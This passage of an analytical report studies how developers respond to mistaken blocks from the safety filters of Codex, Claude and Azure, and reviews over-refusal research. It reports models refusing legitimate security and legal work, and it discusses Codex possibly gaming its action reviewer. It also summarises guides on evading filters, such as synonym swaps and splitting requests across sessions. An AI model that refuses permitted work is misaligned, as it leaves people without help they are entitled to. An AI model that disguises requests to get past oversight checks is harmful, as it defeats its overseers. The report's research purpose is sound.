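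The thread also contains the only clear admission of a workaround. After the system rejected a user's request for an image of a man in an off-shoulder top, the user asked for a different picture, then got the rejected image by asking for a change to that picture. The user called this circumventing the policy and worried about a penalty. But this person was apparently using a chat app, so the episode is weak evidence about API customers.

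### Codex reports and the guides that followed

Codex users often face a problem that rewording a prompt cannot solve, because OpenAI can warn or deactivate the whole account. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, xiehysh reported losing an account on June 21, 2026, after a development team used Codex to scan its own app for vulnerabilities. OpenAI rejected an appeal, and xiehysh filed another. A staff member then found the support case and closed the thread so the discussion could continue in that case.

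*False Positive Account Deactivation* describes how an organisation's account was deactivated after the poster used Codex to write commands for moving the organisation's own servers. The poster asked OpenAI for a manual review. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 received a warning after what the user described as ordinary web design work. An OpenAI representative guessed that a web page editor built with Codex might have triggered it and pointed the user to the appeal form.

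These users may not have known what to reword. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes building a feature that exported account records from the company's own service. Codex completed the work, and a warning arrived about a day later. The developer's appeal failed, and they never learned which prompt had triggered the warning. They asked whether others had changed how they wrote prompts for this kind of work, but nobody in the thread answered. Without knowing which prompt was flagged, a cautious developer might start writing vaguer prompts about everything involving accounts, and no single edit would look like a reaction to a flag.

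Guides fill some of that gap. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, on a blog about Codex, appeared in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI reversed a faulty update to Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's actions. The guide recommends several changes:

- Replace security terms with everyday synonyms where possible.
- Do security work in short, separate sessions, so that suspicious-looking terms do not build up.
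- Put background about the security work in a project file instead of typing it into each prompt.
- Report every false positive through Codex's feedback command.

The guide also advises security professionals to apply for verified access, while warning of long waits.

The synonyms are mostly neutral rewording, and the project file accurately describes the work's purpose to Codex. The guide's reason for using a file is more evasive, since it claims that the classifier treats files differently from prompts. Separate sessions are closer to evasive splitting because the stated aim is to keep the terms from reaching the classifier together. But the guide's example puts a complete review task in one session under the same account, so OpenAI could still connect the sessions afterwards if it kept the records.

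Reporting each error shows OpenAI the classifier's mistakes, whereas rewording prompts in advance keeps those mistakes from appearing. A developer who follows all the advice will report only the prompts that Codex still blocks. Reports could therefore fall even if the classifier remains just as likely to block the original wording.

The guide offers little evidence that its workarounds work. It gives no before-and-after results, and it recommends changing prompts after stating at the start that "no amount of prompt engineering" could resolve the false positives. The issue titles it cites describe interrupted maintenance, system administration and defensive security work, but none mentions a workaround. Its summaries of these issues are second-hand evidence of what the users did.

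The July guide counts at least ten substantial issues between April and July 2026 but cites only eight by number. One of the eight, number 12171, probably dates from February. GitHub numbers issues in order, and *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an April article on the same blog, dates number 12125 to February. The July guide also states that Codex sends risky requests from GPT-5.6 to the older GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6 describes an extra check and an optional retry with Luna, a faster GPT-5.6 model.

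Starting a fresh session, as also advised, may stop terms from accumulating in one conversation, but it would not remove OpenAI's temporary checks on a whole account. According to the blog's August 2026 post, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, users reported that flags persisted across unrelated sessions and after logging out.

The July guide's claim that the volume of feedback directly affects OpenAI's priorities is better supported, but overstated. The April article quotes an OpenAI collaborator thanking a user for a report and saying that it would help tune the classifier. OpenAI's guidance says only that feedback helps improve its systems, and adds that it does not immediately lift checks on an account.

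The blog's other two articles lean more toward clarification. The April article told developers to explain that they wanted to find weaknesses so they could fix them before release. The August article suggested a standing note declaring that all work in a project was defensive, which helps OpenAI only if the note is true of every task. It also suggested, though, that developers frame prompts around the code instead of the threat.

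Guides for other tools and from other publishers vary just as much. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an independent guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends switching to a different Claude model, keeping security discussions out of the sessions that carry out the work, and keeping instructions short. It also recommends saving the IDs of blocked requests to use in a report or refund claim. Its author sells a monthly digest of new workarounds and so has a commercial interest in the problem continuing.

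The software company Aident's *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?* gives nearly the opposite advice. It tells developers not to resend a blocked request through euphemisms, encoding or another model, and to record and report the incident. Developers could learn either to avoid the filter or to document its mistakes, depending on which guide they find first.

### When the provider recommends a rewrite

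Providers recommend widely varying rewrites, as Microsoft's answer to a healthcare developer shows. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, described a telephone assistant that answers patients' questions using public health documents. Azure allowed general questions about vaccine safety but blocked patients' questions about whether a rumour linking vaccines to autism was true.

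On May 20, 2026, a Microsoft staff moderator recommended rephrasing the prompt more clearly, adding context about its purpose, removing unnecessary or sensitive words, testing smaller pieces and checking the filter settings. Clearer phrasing and added context can help the provider understand a request, but removing sensitive words may remove information a reviewer needs to recognise it. Testing smaller pieces can help an honest developer find the cause of a false positive, although an attacker could use the same method to map a filter's boundary.

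A volunteer moderator suggested going further by having Rota's software detect questions about misinformation, rewrite them in neutral clinical language and send only the new version to Azure. The volunteer's sample rewrite still named vaccines and autism, and added that the user wanted a factual public health explanation. That could count as clarification, because it accurately describes the assistant's purpose. But Microsoft would no longer receive the patient's own words, so it couldn't tell from the request whether the patient was worried, hostile or asking about something else. The volunteer also recommended sending the original blocked prompts to support, which would restore some of that information.

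Not every moderator recommends rewording. Microsoft's moderators told Pierre-Yves and Bentley to adjust their filter settings, and told Pierre-Yves how to report false positives. Both options deal with the filter's mistake without changing the prompts the provider receives.

A customer who rewrites a prompt after a provider replies "Please try again with a different prompt" has followed an instruction, so it is unfair to treat every rewrite as an attempt to bypass the rules. But a rewrite can still be evasive even if the provider invited it. Deleting a necessary detail so that the classifier won't recognise the task hides the task, even if a moderator suggested removing sensitive words. OpenAI currently advises omitting only what the outcome doesn't require, which is roughly the same distinction.

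The o1 message offered no such guidance and didn't identify what was wrong with the prompt. It also left customers unsure whether retrying was safe. In the main thread, a customer who had waited nearly four days for support advised others not to retry repeatedly, in case OpenAI banned them. Another planned to stop using the o1 models for the same reason. These posts fit the incentive models' prediction about threats to an account, although the posters may also have given up because nothing they tried had worked.

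### How the responses add up

In the discussions above, 39 posts describe what customers did after a flag or say that they feared suspension. The table counts these posts by type. One post can appear in several rows, and one person may have written several posts.

| Response | Posts |
|---|---:|
| Contacted support, appealed, or asked for a review or looser filter | 24 |
| Worried about suspension or warned others about it | 9 |
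| Reworded a request or renamed tools while keeping the task the same | 5 |
| Used another provider or considered doing so | 3 |
| Removed material | 2 |
| Added an explanation or reassurance | 2 |
| Changed the filter settings | 2 |
| Kept sending requests despite flags | 2 |
| Turned to another account | 2 |
| Planned to stop using the model | 1 |

In eight of the 24 posts in the first row, the customer was still waiting for a reply. Thirteen of the 24 come from the main o1 thread, where rewording often failed and some people posted several updates on their support cases. The table therefore gives a lot of weight to one unusual problem.

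No API customer in these posts admits to inventing a purpose or splitting a task to get past a filter. The closest cases are JaviMaligno's vague tool names and the two customers who turned to other accounts. The counts don't measure what share of developers respond in each way, because the posters were not a representative sample. Many had gone to a provider's site for help, so requests for help were bound to be common.

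The fear of suspension is easier to interpret because customers in very different situations expressed it. One asked whether a developer could lose an account because of a malicious end user. Another, who ran a service for commercial customers, worried that OpenAI would remove the whole organisation. In *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, a developer using a coding assistant in January 2025 asked whether flags on a request to edit and delete chat conversations were counting against the account. These posts show that some customers thought about penalties, but they don't show how often that stopped them from rewording their prompts.

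Readers of these reports can rarely confirm that a flagged request was harmless, although "Hello" is an easy case. Bell did not publish the blocked prompt, and a scan of xiehysh's own app could look the same as a scan of someone else's. Someone who had broken the rules would also have reason to call the flag a false positive. A participant in the thread about o1 and code files pointed out that the feedback providers receive is biased too, because customers complain when a filter blocks something it should have allowed, but nobody reports a harmful prompt that got through.

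Some of the advice may not reflect anyone's experience. Parts of the guides look machine-written, and the staff answer to Rota includes a stray reference to Anthropic's support site while explaining Azure's filters, which suggests an AI tool helped write it. If AI tools draft advice by repeating earlier advice, a workaround recommended in several guides may come from a single untested suggestion.

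Successful workarounds are also likely to go unreported. A developer who changes one word and gets an answer has little reason to write about it, while someone locked out of an account may post every day. Developers who disguised their requests have even less reason to say so on a forum where the provider's staff read the posts and can look up their accounts.

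## What happened when providers widened or narrowed their filters

Filter changes provide evidence that doesn't depend on who chooses to post on a forum. When a provider tightens a filter overnight, customers doing much the same work as the day before get more false positives, and a later loosening removes the extra ones. If false positives drive evasion, evasive requests should become more common after the tightening and less common after the loosening.

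Anthropic and OpenAI made several such changes between April and August 2026. The table gives the prediction for each.

| Date | Change | Evasive requests should |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 launches with stricter filters | Rise |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 launches with a wide safety margin | Rise |
| June 11 | Anthropic announces that a hidden limit in Fable 5 will become visible | Rise among people who build language models |
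| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | Stop, along with all other requests |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with an extra classifier | Rise in coding |
| July 9 | OpenAI changes the component that reviews Codex's actions | Rise |
| July 13 | OpenAI reverses that change | Fall |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | Fall in biology only |

### The April complaints about Opus 4.7

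Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The model's filters soon blocked requests from customers of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor told one customer that the filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6 and produced many false positives on legitimate code.

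In April, more than 30 people complained on the GitHub issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it had blocked apparently harmless content. The Register reported the count, which SC Media repeated in *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The complaints covered prompts in Russian, research on the structure of biological molecules, and teaching material for cybersecurity courses. Some came from customers with an approved exemption for security work, which the filter failed to recognise when they used the API.

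The number is a weak measure of the filter's effect. Opus 4.7 was available for only the second half of April, so the month's total may include complaints about earlier models. SC Media also dates the sharp rise in complaints to October 2025, six months before the launch.

Some of the April refusals had nothing to do with a classifier. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a blog post reviewing that month's Claude Code reports, traced many refusals to an instruction that Anthropic's software added whenever the model read a file. The model treated the instruction as an order not to change the code, wrote a polite explanation and stopped. The post mentions hundreds of such reports, so the size of the April problem depends heavily on whether they are counted. A developer who softened a prompt after one of these refusals would have been trying to avoid triggering a filter that had played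 no part in the refusal.

The closest thing to an observed response is advice to switch models or providers. Cursor's reply suggested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or an older Claude model. In another Cursor thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer who had used Opus 4.6 on an internal project for weeks got an error on every action with Opus 4.7 and couldn't switch back. Another participant expected Anthropic's restrictions to tighten further and recommended a provider with a different outlook.

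An error message could direct users to an honest alternative to evasion. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a user recounts being blocked under the cybersecurity rules after asking Claude Code about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares changes. The message included a link to apply for Anthropic's verified access programme, which had launched with Opus 4.7. Because the programme and a stricter filter arrived together, the programme could have reduced evasion while the filter increased it.

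### Fable 5's hidden limit

When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, described its safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Anthropic openly sent flagged requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Fable 5 itself answered requests about building cutting-edge language models, but Anthropic had limited how useful those answers could be without notifying users. The company disclosed this limit in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing.

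Researchers noticed the limit within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, calling the loss of access "appalling" because it was underhand. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, pointed out that the limit could also affect people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's.

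Within two days of the launch, Anthropic responded to criticism by announcing that it would make its hidden limit visible. Its developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, posted the statement on June 11, and frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces it in full. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic called the hidden limit "the wrong tradeoff". It said a visible limit would be easier to work around, so the company would have to accept more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

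Anthropic said it accepted more false positives because it expected people to work around a visible limit. In this case, the expectation of evasion led to false positives, rather than false positives leading to evasion. Something similar happened with the Amazon report later in June, when the discovery of a bypass led Anthropic to add a broader classifier. If a provider's records showed evasion and false positives rising together, either could be the cause.

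A hidden limit helps the provider keep accurate records of its traffic, because developers who don't know about the limit have no reason to disguise their requests. But those developers also can't report mistakes or trust their own results. In a reply to frb1's copy of the announcement, one developer said the silent limit had made it impossible to tell whether tests of the model were comparable. With a visible fallback, developers could at least sort answers by the model that produced them. Another user was annoyed at having to stop the weaker model, switch back to Fable 5 and try again, though retrying this way doesn't disguise the request.

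Anthropic's switch from a hidden to a visible restriction did not show how much the notice itself changes developers' behaviour. The restriction covered the same subject as before, and developers could now see when it applied, but Anthropic also expected the filter's error rate to rise, and it suspended the whole model the day after the announcement.

Suspicion continued after the hidden limit ended. In late November, the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research at every stage. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that Schirano had built an add-on that sends such work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training.

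Schirano's add-on is the clearest case of departure in this history, and no moderation flag preceded it. Even so, Anthropic can no longer see the redirected work. A study of only what developers do after a flag would miss people who leave because they suspect a filter they can't see.

### How much the launch filter blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June, gives a sense of how broad the launch filters were. It put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, using the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for testing language models. It sent each question in a separate session with the same short instruction to reply with only a letter.

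| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

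The test's author had expected the filter to block some virology questions, because virology was close to its intended target. In the three other subjects, which were in biology, chemistry and medicine, 32 of 45 questions (71%) failed. The author calls this a misfire, whereas Anthropic has explained that it blocked almost all biology intentionally. Both descriptions fit the results, and the blocked coursework is a false positive under the usage policy either way.

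The zeros are weaker evidence, because a filter that blocked one in six computer security questions at random would still have about a 6% chance of letting all 15 through. The security questions also tested knowledge rather than work on code, so the results don't show how the filter treated programmers. Anthropic can change a classifier without changing the model, so the figures apply only to the configuration tested at the time.

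The test measured how often the filter made mistakes but not how people responded. Its software sent each question once in fixed wording. The test also found that blocks in Claude Code arrived as errors instead of answers from a weaker model. Its author warns that a single error could halt a larger job shared among several agents. In the incentive models, a developer has more reason to reword a blocked prompt when there is no fallback.

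### Suspension and return

The export controls of June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as requests came in, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. Developers who switched to another model during that time had a reason unrelated to false positives, and some may not have returned.

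Access resumed on July 1. Anthropic did not say how much the extra classifier increased false positives in coding, or whether developers reworded or split their requests in response.

Two other changes coincided with the return. Until July 7, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5. After that they had to use credits, so a drop in their requests could reflect the price. Anthropic also invited security researchers to look for ways past the cybersecurity safeguards and submit them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. That invitation would have added deliberate bypass attempts to July's traffic.

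### The August change in biology

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

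That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. If the number of correct fallbacks stayed the same, mistaken ones fell by more than 85%. The change mainly helped people with questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, including the kind of question that failed most often in the June test. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

This change is the most useful one for testing whether false positives lead to evasion, because it affected only biology and left the cybersecurity filter unchanged. Suppose that before August 7, users disguised 2% of the biology questions that had been wrongly flagged. Every 1,000 mistaken fallbacks would then lead to 20 disguised requests. If mistaken fallbacks fell to 150 and users disguised questions at the same rate, there would be only three disguised requests. If there were still about 20, something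 other than current false positives must have been producing most of them.

One possible cause is habit. A student who learned in June to phrase biology questions vaguely might keep doing so in September without knowing that the filter had changed. If so, evasion could rise quickly when a filter widens and fall slowly when it narrows.

Professional researchers might do the opposite and reword blocked questions more often. When Fable 5 blocked nearly everything in biology, rewording was probably a waste of effort. After August, a virologist could see that some biology questions got through and might think it worthwhile to try again. Rewording could therefore have fallen among students and risen among researchers, and the overall trend would not show the difference.

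Anthropic asked users to keep sending feedback but published nothing about how those users phrased their questions before or after the update. Comparing August with June is also complicated because the fallback model had changed from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. A better fallback model gives people less reason to disguise a request, even if the filter makes just as many mistakes.

### The four-day Codex change

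OpenAI's July change was shorter and affected a different kind of filter. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit a project's files and run commands. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as contact a website. In April, OpenAI introduced a second AI agent to decide whether to grant that permission in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

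In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven.

Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms that this version became generally available on July 9. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, it came with new instructions for the reviewer, and the reviewer then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. The mistake is understandable because one of the reviewer's jobs, according to OpenAI's documentation, is to stop Codex from sending private data to untrusted destinations. OpenAI restored the old instructions on July 13. The guide quotes OpenAI's release note, which attributes the problem to "a prompting regression", but neither the guide nor the quoted note gives the number of mistaken rejections.

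The accidental change has advantages as an experiment because customers couldn't prepare for it, and the number of users can't have grown much in the four days before the provider reversed it. But two of those days were a weekend, when developers may do different work. Codex's separate cybersecurity classifier also kept making mistakes after the July 13 rollback, as *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* describes, so customers still encountered false positives.

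It is even harder to tell who changed a request. The reviewer judges actions that Codex proposes, and Codex can respond to a rejection on its own. In the OpenAI snapshot, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for Codex trying to game the reviewer, and the system halts a task after repeated rejections. A log from July 9 to 13 could therefore contain many reworded requests that no developer wrote or saw.

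The same article comes closest to offering provider data on how friction affects oversight. Before the automatic reviewer existed, frequent approval requests led frustrated users to switch Codex to an unrestricted mode. Others wrote very broad exceptions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which would let Codex run almost any Python program.

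These users weakened the checks by changing settings that OpenAI offers, without disguising anything. They were annoyed by the number of interruptions, whether or not each one was justified. Their behaviour supports the general idea that people remove a safeguard that gets in their way too often, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would mislead one they couldn't turn off.

### Why complaints are a poor substitute

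Complaints are easy to count, but their number depends partly on how many people use a product. Suppose one in 1,000 wrongly flagged users complains. If the number of users triples while the share who get a false flag halves, complaints rise by 50% even though the filter has improved for the average user.

Press coverage can also lead someone who shrugged off one block to report it after reading that others have the same problem. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* reports that a Reddit thread about the April refusals passed 2,300 upvotes and that The Register had mocked the model in a headline. The Fable 5 launch drew far more attention, partly because of a hidden limit that Anthropic expected to affect very little traffic. The volume of protest reflected how people felt about secrecy as well as how often their requests were flagged.

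The suspension then stopped new complaints about Fable 5's filters, so a graph of complaints would show a fall in the second half of June even though the filters had not become more accurate.

Complaints may also fall because developers have found workarounds, which they have little reason to report.

### The comparison that providers could make

Anthropic's posts on these changes report fallbacks and blocked attacks, and OpenAI's article on its reviewer reports approvals and rejections. None of them reports how many harmless requests customers disguised or split before and after a change, so they do not test the predictions in the table.

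To test whether evasion changed after a filter change, a provider would need to identify evasive requests the same way before and after. If it used the live filter, a narrower filter would catch fewer disguised requests and make evasion seem to fall. It could instead have one reviewer apply the same criteria to stored requests from both periods. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so on August 7 it would have held requests going back to early July.

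The provider could then compare the subject whose filter it had changed with one whose filter it hadn't. If disguised requests fell from 40 to 10 per 100,000 in biology but stayed near 50 in cybersecurity, user growth or a price change probably wouldn't explain the drop, because either should affect both subjects. If both fell, the biology update probably wasn't the cause. The reviewer would still have to separate honest users from attackers, who would keep disguising their requests however few mistakes the filter made.

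The same method would suit a later restriction. By November 1, Claude Code was refusing to help recreate existing video games, according to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026). Developers complained that the rule also blocked commissioned work and allowed no exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* adds that users reported blocks on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). If those developers are right, a studio with permission to remake a game could not get an exemption by honestly explaining its project. Anthropic could check whether such studios began describing their projects as something else.

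On October 29, OpenAI updated Codex with clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Developers can now respond to a false positive by selecting wording that Codex supplies. This makes rewording easier to observe but harder to interpret, because any count of rewritten prompts after that date would need to separate those selections from changes that developers made themselves.

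## Tests of whether rewording pays and stating a purpose backfires

Researchers who can't see a provider's records can still send a model two versions of a request and compare the answers. If the version with less information succeeds more often, honest developers can benefit from leaving information out, and the incentive models predict that some will.

The most relevant test comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in this contest defend live computer systems against professional attackers, with the organisers' permission, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

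### The cost of mentioning authorisation

The answers came from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. They counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of the answers. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%).

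Refusals were most common on tasks where defenders have to discuss attacks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing system settings and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. The table shows refusal rates by prompt content.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Security vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
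| Statement of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Statement of authorisation, in prompts with security vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| Statement of authorisation, before and after its removal from the same tasks | 21.8% | 13.7% |

The first three rows compare different prompts, so students who mentioned authorisation may simply have asked for riskier things. The last row compares the same technical requests before and after the researchers had a language model remove any mention of authorisation or affiliation. Refusals fell by about eight percentage points.

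The students had told the truth about their work, and their honesty in effect counted against them. Leaving out a true statement of purpose to get past a safeguard would be evasive.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A statement of authorisation may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. Alternatively, models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, because attackers often claim to be security researchers.

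### Words or meaning

A developer can get past a mistaken refusal with a synonym if the model reacts to single words, but has to change more than a word if it reacts to what the whole prompt seems to be about.

To find out which matters more, Campbell and colleagues trained statistical models to predict which prompts had been refused. They scored each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

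A predictor based only on whether a prompt contained security vocabulary or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused prompts also resembled each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one. The researchers concluded that models respond more to similarity in meaning than to keywords.

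The low keyword score is weaker evidence than it looks because the keywords were rare. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained security vocabulary, and that these drew about 37 of the 291 refusals. A keyword can't help rank the prompts that lack it, so the AUC stays close to 0.5 even if the keyword nearly triples the risk of refusal. Embeddings reflect a text's vocabulary as well as its meaning, so their higher score doesn't fully separate the two.

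### How solid is the authorisation effect?

The authorisation result is based on few prompts. The percentages imply that about 135 prompts contained a statement of authorisation, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% means roughly 11 fewer refusals. The 50% in the third row comes from about ten prompts.

The labels are also rough. The search for authorisation counted phrases such as "our network" and "competition", which don't necessarily claim permission. The search for refusals counted warnings about misuse, even if the model went on to help. When three researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the automatic search had found them in 50%. If mentioning authorisation mainly prompted extra warnings, the search would have counted some of them as refusals.

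The rewriting may have changed more than the authorisation. In the paper's example, a student wanted a password-testing tool for a competition try-out, to train other students. The rewritten version described the event more vaguely and didn't mention the trainees, so either change could have affected the answer.

Another problem is that some refused prompts will succeed on a second try without any changes, because models choose their words partly at random. Campbell and colleagues don't report resubmitting the original prompts for comparison. They describe rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If they kept the first answers to the accepted prompts, chance could only lower the refusal rate, because no accepted prompt was tried again.

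Sending the same prompt again can also change the outcome. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different outcomes on different tries. Outcomes varied more for prompts the models were more likely to answer, so harmless prompts near the boundary might be even less stable.

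Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, came closer to a developer's situation by retrying refused prompts from outside the harmful set. Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and sent each prompt four more times, unchanged, to every model that had refused it. The share of these prompts that received both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude prompts that a model answered all four times. A looser count raised every model's share to between 22% and 35%.

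In the competition study, about 37% of the refusals disappeared after the prompts were rewritten. Chance could explain some of that fall, but nobody can tell how much without a comparison group of unchanged prompts.

### A stronger test with legal work

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems. The researchers tested four small models that law offices could run on their own computers to keep case files confidential. They drew 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and sent each one with and without an introduction. In one introduction the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and in another, legal counsel at a national supreme court. They set the temperature to zero to reduce the role of chance.

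The introductions made refusals 2 to 20 times as common. The increase was statistically significant for Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus, but not for Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts when they had no introduction. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim to be a lawyer than after an instruction to ignore their restrictions.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments. In English, Llama refused 18.8% of the requests when the user gave no introduction and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for the supreme court. The same claim raised Apertus's refusals from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen refused almost no requests with or without the claim.

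This is better evidence that a statement about the user can cause refusals, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But the researchers didn't try an unrelated occupation, so the models may have reacted to any personal introduction rather than to the legal authority. The models were also far smaller than those most API customers use, and ran without a provider's separate safety classifier.

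The results differ too much between models for "stating a purpose backfires" to be a general rule. A lawyer using Llama would have a strong reason to leave out the introduction, while one using Qwen would gain almost nothing by doing so.

### Rewording without hiding anything

A developer may be able to get past a mistaken refusal by rewording the request, without omitting anything. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) took 2,000 prompts from collections of harmless requests and generated five paraphrases of each, keeping about 10,000 prompts after automatic checks. Models often accepted one version and refused a close equivalent. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 62.2% for the larger of two Llama 2 models. The similarity check was fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have asked for slightly different things.

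*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) identified the words that triggered mistaken refusals in four Llama models and found that rephrasing the prompts made the models more willing to answer safe requests.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to point the other way. They asked 16 open models to classify texts, for example by offensiveness, and varied the wording of the instructions and the persona, meaning the kind of person whose judgement the model should give. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. The larger Llama 2 model refused 87% of the offensiveness questions, while one of the Llama 3.2 models refused 0.1%. Newer models generally reacted less to personas, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

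These personas described race, gender, religion or disability, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when developers describe their own work. Its result on wording is compatible with the paraphrase tests. Suppose a model refuses one of five wordings of every harmless request, but which one varies from request to request. No style of wording would be better on average, yet a developer whose first attempt failed would succeed with any of the other four.

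In that situation, neutral rewording works as well as disguise, so the developer has no reason to hide anything. If a test compared the original prompt only with an evasive rewrite, the whole improvement would look like an effect of the evasion. The test also needs a neutral rewrite of the same prompt.

Jordan tested a bigger change by rewriting refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, into 265 new prompts that asked only for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of them on every try. The new prompts openly ask for less, so a developer who needed working code would still not have it. Jordan notes that these rewrites still need to be compared with paraphrases that keep the original request.

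Changing the stated beneficiary made no clear difference to refusals, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by describing a good cause. When Jordan rewrote 100 requests to change who would benefit, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model refused 74.8% of those that would benefit other people and 76.5% of those that would benefit only the user.

### Refusals and blocks in 2026

Current models refuse far fewer harmless prompts than some older ones, but that comparison leaves out classifier blocks. In August 2026, Jordan measured both refusals and classifier blocks on over-refusal benchmarks, which are sets of prompts that look risky but that their creators consider harmless. Of the models tested, only Opus 5 had a substantial rate of classifier blocks.

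| Benchmark | Opus 5, blocked by classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
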